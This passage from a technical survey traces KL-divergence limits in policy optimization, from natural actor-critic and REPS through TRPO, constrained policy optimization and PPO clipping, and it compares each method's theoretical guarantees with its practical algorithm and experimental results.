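where v₀ is the value of the starting state. The values of all later states cancel, as they do in the performance difference lemma. Least squares then gives w and v₀. Long episodes make the estimate less accurate because their returns vary more. For those, Peters and Schaal also had a version that learns a value function step by step.

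They tested the episodic version on a Sarcos robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to hit a soft baseball off a stand as far as possible, and the reward was the distance minus a penalty for joint acceleration. Ten parameters per joint determined the swing. The program first imitated a demonstration, but the copied swing missed the ball. Deisenroth and colleagues report that the arm hit it reliably after 200 to 300 trials. The regression has 71 unknowns, one for each of the 70 parameters plus v₀, so 300 trials are enough for only four separate updates unless the program reuses old episodes.

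Peters and Schaal (2007), then at the University of Southern California, reported that the episodic method beat earlier algorithms by at least an order of magnitude at learning such movements. The theory shows only that exact regression yields the natural gradient, and that a sufficiently small step along the exact natural gradient improves the policy. With 71 unknowns and a few hundred noisy returns, the regression is not exact. The step size β was also fixed, so the KL divergence of an update, about ½β² gᵀF⁻¹g, varied with the gradient g and quadrupled when g doubled.

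### A limit that includes the states

In *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010), Peters, Mülling and Altun, then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, replaced the local approximation with a limit on the KL divergence itself. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence, and the method is usually called REPS.

Let q(s, a) be the share of the data in which the program was in state s and took action a. Let p(s, a) be the corresponding share of time under the new policy. REPS chooses p to maximize the average reward Σ p(s, a) r(s, a), subject to two main constraints:

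- KL(p‖q) ≤ δ.
- The new policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so that p describes a possible long-run behavior of the robot.

The limit on KL divergence restricts changes in the state distribution as well as in the action probabilities. The KL divergence equals the divergence between the new and old state distributions plus the average divergence between the new and old action probabilities over the states that the new policy visits. If the new policy would spend any time in a state that is missing from the data, KL(p‖q) is infinite and the constraint rules that policy out.

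The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the solution

p(s, a) = q(s, a) exp(η B(s, a)) / Z

B(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(next state) − V(s)

This is exponential reweighting again, with B in the place of the advantage. The numbers V(s) are the multipliers for the constraints on the states, and they work like a value function. To find them and the step size η, the program minimizes the dual function

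g(η, V) = (1/η) ( δ + ln Σ q(s, a) exp(η B(s, a)) )

The user sets only δ, and η adjusts to the size of the rewards at every update. In the three-action example from the background section, a limit of 0.122 nats gives η = 1. The minimum of the dual function is then 0.538, which equals the expected reward of the new policy.

Exact REPS cannot make the policy worse. If q is the old policy's true long-run distribution, keeping the old policy satisfies every constraint, so the best allowed policy is at least as good. When the limit binds, the average reward rises by at least δ/η, by the same argument as for a single state. This result does not require a worst case over all states, because the constraints already account for which states the new policy will visit. It follows directly from the setup, although Peters and colleagues did not state an improvement bound.

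The practical algorithm loses this guarantee. A robot has too many states for one constraint each, so REPS matches only the averages of some chosen features, and the resulting p may not correspond to any behavior the robot can produce. REPS also computes the new probabilities only at the sampled actions. With continuous actions, it has to fit a policy to those weighted samples, and the fitted policy can exceed the limit.

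It also replaces the average over next states with the one state that followed. This favors risky actions, because the exponential function gives lucky outcomes too much weight. Suppose η = 1 and one action always yields 1, while another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, but the certain action gets a weight of e ≈ 2.72, while the risky one gets an average weight of (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledged the bias but found that it did little harm when the system was not very noisy.

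In experiments on three small problems, averaged over 150 runs, REPS learned faster than ordinary and natural gradients, even though Peters and colleagues had tuned the gradient methods for maximum performance. They also used REPS in simulated table tennis, where the program had to choose among many prepared strokes and earned a reward of 1 for each successful hit. Its success rate started at about 24% and settled at about 39%, but reached up to 59% with a better starting policy. This suggests that staying close to the data cannot make up for poor data, even though the limit was supposed to prevent such premature convergence.

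Robots also learned without a KL limit on policy change. Deisenroth and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Barrett arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The algorithm, PoWER, averages the variations it has tried, weighting each by its return, and does not bound the distance from the old policy. After a demonstration and 75 trials, the arm caught the ball reliably. Another method without a KL limit raised a table tennis robot's rate of hitting the ball from 30% to 80% in 100 trials. A hierarchical version of REPS, which does have a KL limit, needed 300 trials to learn two ways of winding a ball on a string around a pole. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the first two show that a KL limit was not necessary for success on a real robot. All of these policies had few parameters, and most started from demonstrations, which already kept the search close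 to sensible movements.

### KL divergence as a cost of control

Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen developed another use of KL divergence in control theory. There were personal links between the two lines of work: Kakade thanked both Todorov and Bagnell in his thesis, and named Todorov among those who had influenced his early ideas at the Gatsby Unit. But KL control solves a different problem. It starts from passive dynamics p₀(s′|s), the probabilities of the next state when the controller does nothing. The controller can replace them with other probabilities u(s′|s) and pays λ for each nat of divergence. Its objective is to maximize the expected total of

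r(s) − λ KL( u(·|s) ‖ p₀(·|s) )

over all the steps of an episode. If V(s) is the best achievable total from state s onward, the optimal controller is

u(s′|s) = p₀(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/λ) / Z(s)

Substituting this into the equation for V gives

exp(V(s)/λ) = exp(r(s)/λ) × Σ p₀(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/λ)

This equation is linear in exp(V/λ), whereas optimal control problems usually require a maximization in every state. Its solution is the average of exp(total reward/λ) over uncontrolled trajectories, so a program can estimate it by sampling those trajectories and recording their rewards. Kappen's path integral control is a continuous-time version.

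The KL term in KL control is a reference penalty, with the passive dynamics as the reference, and it is part of the task itself. The formulas look like those of REPS, but REPS uses a step limit. Suppose the uncontrolled system succeeds 1% of the time, success is worth 1, and λ is 0.2. The optimal controller multiplies the odds of success by e⁵ ≈ 148 and succeeds 60% of the time, however long training lasts. If the same KL term were only a step limit, a second update would raise the success rate to 99.6%.

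A reference penalty also means that an improvement guarantee applies to the full objective rather than to reward alone. In KL control, a new policy that moves back toward the passive dynamics can score higher on this objective while earning less reward. Language model training later used both kinds of KL term.

A penalty for departing from a reference limits the size of each step when each solution becomes the reference for the next problem. Rawlik and colleagues studied such iterations and showed that they can approach the solution of the original control problem, which has no KL cost. Robot algorithms did something similar for practical reasons. Policy Improvement with Path Integrals (PI²) tries variations of the latest movement, because random uncontrolled motion would rarely produce anything useful. Deisenroth and colleagues describe the justification for this practice as heuristic. The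 theory also requires a fixed relationship between the noise in the controls and their cost, so that noisier controls have a lower cost. A later version of PI² dropped that requirement and learned better, but lost its theoretical basis.

### Local models and guided policy search

Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley presented a method for training neural network controllers in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (2014). The method runs a controller, fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step, and uses these models to compute a better controller. Because the models are accurate only near the recorded trajectories, the method limits the KL divergence between the new and old trajectory distributions. A neural network then learns to reproduce the behavior of several such controllers. The method needed far fewer samples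 than methods without a model of the dynamics. Levine and Abbeel also worked on "Trust Region Policy Optimization", which appeared the following year.

Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), some of them at Carnegie Mellon, later connected this approach to conservative policy iteration in *Dual Policy Iteration*. They studied algorithms that alternate between two policies. A planner searches for a better policy within a fixed total variation distance of the current one, and a fast policy then imitates the planner, also with a limited step. Their bound on the improvement resembles the 2002 bound for conservative policy iteration, with an additional gain from the planner.

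The model needs to be accurate only for the states and actions that the current policy produces. But the possible loss from planning with a learned model includes a term proportional to γα/(1 − γ)², where α is the planner's distance limit. At γ = 0.99 this expression equals 9,900α, so the theorem guarantees improvement only if the planner finds a very large gain within that limit. In experiments, the algorithm still needed substantially fewer samples than conservative policy iteration, but more computation per update.

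## 2015: trust region policy optimization, from theorem to algorithm

Conservative policy iteration guarantees improvement only for mixtures of stored policies, which are impractical with neural networks. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the Berkeley researchers John Schulman, Sergey Levine, Philipp Moritz, Michael Jordan and Pieter Abbeel extended the guarantee to any two stochastic policies and derived a practical algorithm, TRPO, from it.

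*Trust Region Policy Optimization* appeared at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It is also in the 2025 program because it received an honorable mention for ICML's Test of Time Award, which went to Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy for batch normalization, a technique for training deep networks. The 2025 entry repeats the original abstract and adds no new result.

### A bound for any two policies

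Schulman and colleagues measure performance by the plain discounted return J(π), without the factor 1 − γ from 2002. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, J ranges from 0 to 100. Their surrogate objective is

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A(s, a) over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions

where A is the advantage under the old policy. At the old policy, L has the same value and the same gradient as J, so a short enough step that raises L also raises J. The theorem gives a measure of "short enough". Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

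J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

The 2002 proof relied on a coin flip before every decision, but two arbitrary policies involve no such flip. Schulman and colleagues instead used a coupling, which draws both policies' actions from the same random number so that they agree as often as possible. Suppose the old policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.6. A number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each policy takes the first action if the number is below its own probability. The actions then differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.1, the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions. Such a coupling exists for any two distributions, so the policies disagree with probability at most α in every state.

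The penalty is quadratic in α because the proof uses the coupling twice. In any given state, the old policy's expected advantage is zero, so the new policy's expected advantage can be nonzero only because the two policies sometimes choose different actions. They do so with probability at most α, and two advantages differ by at most 2ε, so the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε in absolute value.

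Now run both policies side by side from the same starting state. The probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. If they have not, they are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. If they have, the expected advantages in their two states can differ by up to 4αε. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ), and the discounted sum over all steps is

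4εγα² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)))

which is never more than the penalty in the theorem.

For the same α, this penalty is at least twice the one for mixtures. The main text of one version of the paper uses the 2002 constant of 2 instead of 4, but both proofs in its appendix, one by coupling and one by perturbation theory, give 4.

### Why performance never falls

The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence. The bound therefore still holds with α² replaced by KL_max, the largest value of KL(π_old‖π_new) in any state. This gives a lower bound on the performance of any policy π:

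LB(π) = L(π) − C × KL_max(π_old, π), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

In its ideal form, the algorithm computes every advantage exactly and then picks the policy with the highest LB. At the old policy the penalty is zero, so LB equals J there. Everywhere else LB is at most J. It follows that

J(π_new) ≥ LB(π_new) ≥ LB(π_old) = J(π_old)

This is a minorize-maximize method. It maximizes a function that lies below the objective and touches it at the current point, so any increase in that function guarantees at least as large an increase in the objective, and no one has to run the new policy to check that it is better. Expectation maximization, a standard method for fitting statistical models, works the same way. The step is also a proximal update, and Schulman and colleagues noted its similarity to proximal gradient methods and mirror descent.

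The permitted steps are tiny, however. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε. The surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 200αε, which Pinsker's inequality limits to about 141ε√KL_max. The guaranteed gain can therefore be positive only if 141√KL_max exceeds 39,600 KL_max, so KL_max must be below about 0.000013 nats. A policy with two equally likely actions could raise the probability of one of them only from 50% to about 50.25%, and even that assumes the largest possible gain in every state the old policy visits.

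### The practical algorithm

Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that with the theoretical C, "the step sizes would be very small". TRPO instead solves a different problem at each update:

maximize L(π_new) subject to average KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" set δ to 0.01 nats in all its locomotion and Atari experiments. This is about 780 times the largest KL_max for which the bound could be positive, and it lets the two-action policy raise one action's probability from 50% to about 57%. The guarantee of monotonic improvement therefore covers none of the updates that used the full radius.

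"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also gives a practical reason for replacing the penalty with a limit, which is that it was "hard to robustly choose the penalty coefficient". But with a fixed limit, the size of the step no longer depends on the size of the advantage. Unlike the 2002 algorithm, TRPO tries to move the full radius every time, even if most of the apparent advantage is noise.

The limit also applies to the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visited, rather than the maximum. Limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical. Schulman and colleagues called the average a "heuristic approximation".

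The ideal algorithm needs exact advantages, and TRPO estimates them from samples. Its surrogate weights each sampled action by the importance ratio, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the probability with which it was drawn. There are two ways to collect the data:

- Single path: run the old policy and use the discounted rewards after each action as the estimate of its value.
- Vine: return the simulator to some of the visited states, try several actions in each, and follow each with a short run. Using the same random numbers for all the runs from one state makes the comparison between actions less noisy. This takes far more simulation and is impossible on a physical robot that cannot be reset to an arbitrary state.

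Schulman and colleagues wrote that their theory "ignores estimation error for the advantage function". They added that the 2002 paper had dealt with this error and that the same arguments would apply to their theory, but they did not work out the details.

Finally, TRPO solves the constrained problem only approximately. It replaces L with a linear function and the KL divergence with the quadratic form ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in parameters and F is the Fisher matrix. The best direction is then the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of L. For the Atari policy, with 33,500 parameters, F would have about 1.1 billion entries. The conjugate gradient method approximates F⁻¹g without storing F, because it uses only products of F with a vector, each of which takes about as much work as a gradient. Ten products per update were enough, and computing them on a tenth of the data reduced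 their total work to about that of one gradient on all the data.

The algorithm then scales the direction s so that the quadratic form equals δ, which gives a step length of √(2δ/(sᵀFs)). Starting from this length, a line search shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the average KL divergence is within the limit.

Schulman and colleagues disclosed these departures. Their section on the practical algorithm lists the change from a penalty to a limit, the use of the average and the neglect of estimation error, and an appendix describes the approximate solution. The abstract also mentions "approximations that deviate from the theory", but readers who remember only its phrase "guaranteed monotonic improvement" could easily think the guarantee applies to the practical algorithm.

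### What the line search can catch

The line search restores part of the test that classical trust region methods apply to each step. It compares the linear approximation with the sampled surrogate and the quadratic approximation with the sampled KL divergence, and it rejects steps for which the approximations overestimated the improvement or underestimated the divergence by too much. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw "large steps that cause a catastrophic degradation of performance".

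But the surrogate only approximates the return, and the line search does not run the new policy, so it can accept an update that makes the policy worse. In Kakade's two-state example, from the section on conservative policy iteration, the old policy always takes action 1 and never leaves state i, so its return is 50. Suppose an update raises the probability of action 2 to 0.00995 in i and, because both states share network weights, to 1 in j. The KL divergence is 0.01 nats in i and infinite in j, but j does not count toward the average because the old policy never goes there. The surrogate predicts that the return will rise by about 0.5, so the line search accepts the step, but the true return falls to about 25.

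With a limit of 0.01 nats in every state, the return would have stayed at about 50. Exact REPS, which also limits changes in the state distribution, would not have allowed the update. TRPO limits only changes in the action probabilities, which, according to Schulman and colleagues, avoids a computationally intensive nonlinear optimization at every update.

### Experiments

The locomotion tasks used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three two-dimensional, jointed robots had to learn to swim, hop and walk from simple rewards for forward progress. Their policies were neural networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters, respectively. Training took 200 updates, with 50,000 simulated time steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and walker. A fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, used a linear policy with six parameters.

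Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions. The most informative comparison was with the natural gradient at a fixed step size, because it updates the policy in the same direction as TRPO. Schulman and colleagues tried step sizes spaced by factors of three and kept the best. The natural gradient did well on the two easier tasks, but the hopper and the walker never learned to move forward. This is good evidence for fixing the KL divergence of each update rather than the step size.

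The evidence for replacing the maximum KL divergence with the average is weaker. A version that constrained the maximum was feasible only on the cart-pole task, where it learned somewhat more slowly. The learning curves also don't establish that performance rose at every update, because each curve averages five runs and can rise even when some of them fall.

The policy played seven Atari games using only the screen images as input. Training took 500 updates and about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The table compares TRPO with two earlier methods: deep Q-learning, which learns action values with a neural network, and UCC-I, which trains a network to imitate a tree search.

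| Game | Random play | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168.0 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 741 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
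| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 692 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

The single-path version beat deep Q-learning in four games, in two of them by less than 5%, and UCC-I had the highest score in all seven. Schulman and colleagues ran each version only once per game and warned that results vary substantially between runs, so the small differences mean little. They were more interested in showing that one method, not designed for games, could handle both robot control and image input.

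### A bound with an average distance

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, gave the average KL divergence a theoretical basis. The new policy can reach an unfamiliar state only by first acting differently in a familiar one. The change in the state distribution should therefore depend on how much the policies differ in the old policy's states, and Achiam proved that

TV(new state distribution, old state distribution) ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) × average TV(π_new, π_old)

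where the average runs over the old policy's states. In the two-state example, the right-hand side is 0.985, and the new policy in fact spends 49.6% of its discounted time in j.

Let Ā be the policy advantage, and let ε′ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. The improvement bound is then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × ( Ā − (2γε′/(1 − γ)) × average TV(π_new, π_old) )

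The distance is now an average that a program can estimate from its data, but ε′ is still a maximum over all states, including those the data do not cover.

For TRPO, this leads to a limit on the damage from one update. The old policy satisfies the constraint and has a policy advantage of zero, so the best policy within the limit has an Ā of at least zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2). Performance can therefore fall by no more than

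√(2δ) γε′ / (1 − γ)²

The proof requires only that the new policy's surrogate is no worse than the old policy's and that the average KL divergence between the two policies is at most δ. The line search checks both conditions on sampled data, so the result holds even if the conjugate gradient method solved the problem poorly, as long as the samples are accurate.

With TRPO's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 1,400ε′. In the two-state example ε′ is 0.5, so the theorem allows a loss of 700 when the policy can lose at most 50. To guarantee a loss below 1, δ would have to be about 0.00000002 nats. The theorem also allows a loss at every update. It justifies the form of TRPO's constraint, but not the radius that made the algorithm useful.

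Achiam also extended the improvement bound to estimated advantages. The penalty adds the estimation error in each state to γε′/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that term is 99ε′, so an error as large as ε′ increases the penalty by only about 1%. The 2016 paper contains no experiments.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the same bound for problems with safety limits. Besides earning rewards, the program incurs costs, for example 1 for each step in an unsafe state, and its expected discounted cost must not exceed a limit d. Their algorithm, CPO, adds to the TRPO update the condition that a surrogate for the new policy's cost must not exceed d. By the argument above, the true cost can then exceed d by at most √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)², where ε_C is the equivalent of ε′ for costs.

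Like TRPO, the practical version of CPO uses linear and quadratic approximations followed by a line search. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. In most experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

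They tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task, the program earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the other, which left out the humanoid, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO brought the average cost close to the limit in every experiment.

A competing method gradually adjusted the weight on the cost during training. It usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. The four-legged robot's costs rose sharply at around update 350, when it learned to run. With fixed weights, the results were very sensitive to the exact value. On the circle task, the same robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

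These results are much better than the worst-case theorem guarantees. Achiam and colleagues acknowledged most of the gap, explaining that the fully guaranteed update "will take too-small steps in practice" and that approximation errors could lead CPO to break the limit. But when comparing CPO with earlier work, they wrote that it "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". Their theorem does not support this claim, because it explicitly allows the cost to exceed the limit.

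## 2017 to 2020: proximal policy optimization and what clipping constrains

Every TRPO update needs conjugate gradients, a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and a line search. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, they called TRPO "relatively complicated" and noted that it does not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value function.

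Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects a batch of data with the current policy and then takes many small gradient steps on it. In the robot benchmarks, each batch had 2,048 time steps, and PPO went through it ten times in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps. Without some limit, so many steps on the same data would carry the policy far from the rollout policy, which generated the batch. PPO has two variants, which use different limits.

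One variant subtracts a KL penalty from the surrogate objective:

average of r A − β KL(π_old‖π_new)

Here A is the estimated advantage of a sampled action and r is its importance ratio. As in the work on TRPO, no fixed β worked well across problems, so PPO adapts it. If the measured KL divergence after an update is more than 1.5 times a target, β doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. The new β applies only to the next update, so PPO does not undo an update that went too far.

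The other variant has no penalty. It maximizes the clipped objective,

average of min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The usual ε is 0.2.

### Six cases

The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage and the position of the ratio. For ε = 0.2, each sample contributes one of these terms:

| | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
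|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | rA: pushes r up | rA: pushes r up | 1.2A: no push |
| A negative | 0.8A: no push | rA: pushes r down | rA: pushes r down |

Once a good action has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The minimum ensures that a sample keeps its full gradient if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, however far. Without it, a good action whose probability had fallen by half would lose the gradient that could restore it. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on all their robot tasks.

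Because of the minimum, the clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped surrogate. The introduction to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* calls it a lower bound on "the performance of the policy", which does not follow, because the surrogate itself can overestimate performance. The later technical section correctly describes it only as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, and the paper contains no improvement theorem.

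### What clipping leaves open

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the new policy equals the rollout policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The size of that step depends on the gradient and the learning rate.

In the two-action policy from the background section, both actions have probability 0.5 at θ = 0. If their advantages are 1 and −1, the gradient of the clipped objective is 0.5. A learning rate of 4, deliberately too large, moves θ to 2 in one step. The probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, the ratios 1.76 and 0.24, and the KL divergence 0.43 nats, which is 43 times the limit in the original TRPO experiments. Neither sample now contributes to the gradient, so plain gradient steps leave the policy there for the rest of the batch. A KL penalty with β = 1 would pull it back, because the penalty's gradient at this point is −0.38 and the surrogate's is 0.21. *Beyond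 the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clipped objective as having no formal trust region, only a region where the gradient is not zero.

A ratio can also keep moving after it has left the interval. The samples share the network's parameters, so a step that raises the probability of one action can also raise another's. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough gradient step pushes a clipped ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in that direction. Across a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Momentum adds to the problem because the optimizer keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

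Even when the sampled action's ratio stays inside the interval, the probabilities of the other actions in the same state can change a lot. Suppose the old policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the sampled action is the first, and the new policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The ratio is 1, but KL(π_old‖π_new) is infinite. Wang and colleagues proved that keeping the ratio inside the interval does not bound the KL divergence for policies with three or more discrete actions or for Gaussian policies.

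Even if clipping kept the ratio of every action in every state between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could only be limited to at most 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the penalty in the 2015 bound for TRPO would then be as high as 396 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate gain could be at most 20 times the largest advantage. For the bound to guarantee improvement at that worst-case distance, the clipping parameter ε would have to be below about 0.01, which is about a twentieth of PPO's usual 0.2.

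### The original benchmarks

Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task and a million time steps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
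| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The evidence for limiting policy updates in some way is strong, although the score without a limit is negative because of a single task. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scores 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, which is a smaller difference than the 0.12 drop from raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3.

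PPO also did better than TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues then compared it with two earlier methods, A2C and ACER, on 49 Atari games. On average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, PPO was best in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in 1. On average score over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER was best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

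### Does PPO keep its trust region?

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, measured what PPO and TRPO do during training on simulated robots. They first compared gradient estimates with one another and with a reference gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. Each estimate used about 2,000 pairs, as in standard implementations. On the harder tasks and later in training, the estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the reference, even while the policy was still improving. The learned value function was off by about 50%.

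They also checked whether increasing the surrogate increased the true reward, and early in training it usually did. Later, PPO's steps often lowered the reward, even with more data. TRPO's surrogate tracked the reward much better when it had enough data. The mismatch reflects advantage errors that the TRPO theorem does not account for, and these errors appear to be large.

TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, but the maximum over the sampled states was several orders of magnitude higher than that limit. PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε. Wang and colleagues later found that, with an upper limit of 1.2, the largest ratios were above 4 on almost all tasks, and on three of the six robot tasks more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping interval after an update.

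PPO did keep the average KL divergence small, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed this to details of the standard code, because a stripped-down version of PPO did not. Two years later, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found instead that both versions kept it small when tuned well. The acknowledgments thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in the initial implementation, so the 2018 result for the stripped-down version deserves little weight, though the finding about the ratios held up.

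### Code details and learning rates

Engstrom and colleagues listed nine features of OpenAI's public PPO code that the 2017 paper barely mentions or leaves out. For example, the code rescales and clips rewards, normalizes observations, lowers the learning rate over time and clips the value function's updates. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, using at least 80 runs for each average.

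| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beats TRPO by 501 points, but without the code details it is 56 points behind. On Hopper, the PPO update alone accounts for 99 of the 470 points gained. On Humanoid, TRPO with the code details beats every version of PPO. The code details explain most of PPO's advantage on these tasks, and the results in the table don't consistently favor clipping over TRPO's update.

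Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that PPO does not need clipping to perform well. Wang and colleagues had objected to the similar claim in the 2018 paper. In their experiments, either removing clipping or widening ε to 0.6 made training fail on all the robot tasks.

Differences in learning rate probably explain much of this disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings for PPO without clipping and chose policy learning rates five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. They also limited the size of each gradient for PPO without clipping, but not for standard PPO. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0003 for their PPO variants on robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues used the same rate when PPO without a limit scored −0.39. Some limit on how far the policy moves therefore appears necessary, but a smaller learning rate can provide much of it.

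### Failures outside the benchmarks

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, argued that the usual benchmarks hide some of PPO's weaknesses. One of their tests has a single state and 100 actions. Half the actions earn nothing, nearly all the rest earn about 0.5, and one earns 1 on average. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs. If the best action does not appear in the first batches, the mediocre ones gain probability, and the best one becomes even less likely to appear. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, clipping still failed in 15% of runs. A KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the KL version succeeded in only about 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%.

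Another test had continuous actions, with high reward only between −1.0 and −0.8. PPO found this interval, narrowed its Gaussian policy around it, and then jumped out of it after about ten updates. A narrow Gaussian responds strongly to samples far from its center, and clipping did not limit the size of the jump. A KL penalty reduced the problem. Replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which stays within fixed limits, also reduced it and doubled PPO's reward on the Humanoid benchmark.

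These problems are deliberately simple, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Hsu and colleagues found that, with Beta policies, KL penalties and clipping performed about equally well on the standard robot benchmarks. They distinguished their work from *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2020 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues of more than 50 design choices. Such studies can find settings that do well on the robot benchmarks, but they do not test for failures elsewhere.

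In earlier work on Trust Region-Guided PPO, Wang and colleagues described a related problem, in which a good action that starts out unlikely may never catch up with likelier ones. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to increase it further, but an action with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012. The method adapts the clipping interval to each action using a KL criterion. Some reasoning models were later trained with only the upper limit raised.

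*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* instead subtracts a KL penalty with weight α from the objective when the KL divergence exceeds a limit δ and the sample's surrogate term has improved. This version scored 25% higher than PPO on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper, but slightly lower on Swimmer. The paper's proof of monotonic improvement uses the maximum KL divergence over all states and sets α to C, the very large penalty weight in TRPO's theory. The robot experiments used the divergence in each sampled state, with α = 5. The abstract mentions the guarantee but not this difference, although the body says that the maximum is for the analysis.

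### Convergence proofs

Most proofs that "PPO" converges concern a modified algorithm. Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, analyzed the version with a KL penalty, in the direction KL(π_new‖π_old), and very wide neural networks. They treated each update as an approximate mirror descent step. According to Hsu and colleagues, the result requires a set of policies that contains all mixtures of its members, and it does not carry over to clipping. For example, their 100-action problem meets the conditions for the KL version, but clipping still often fails on it.

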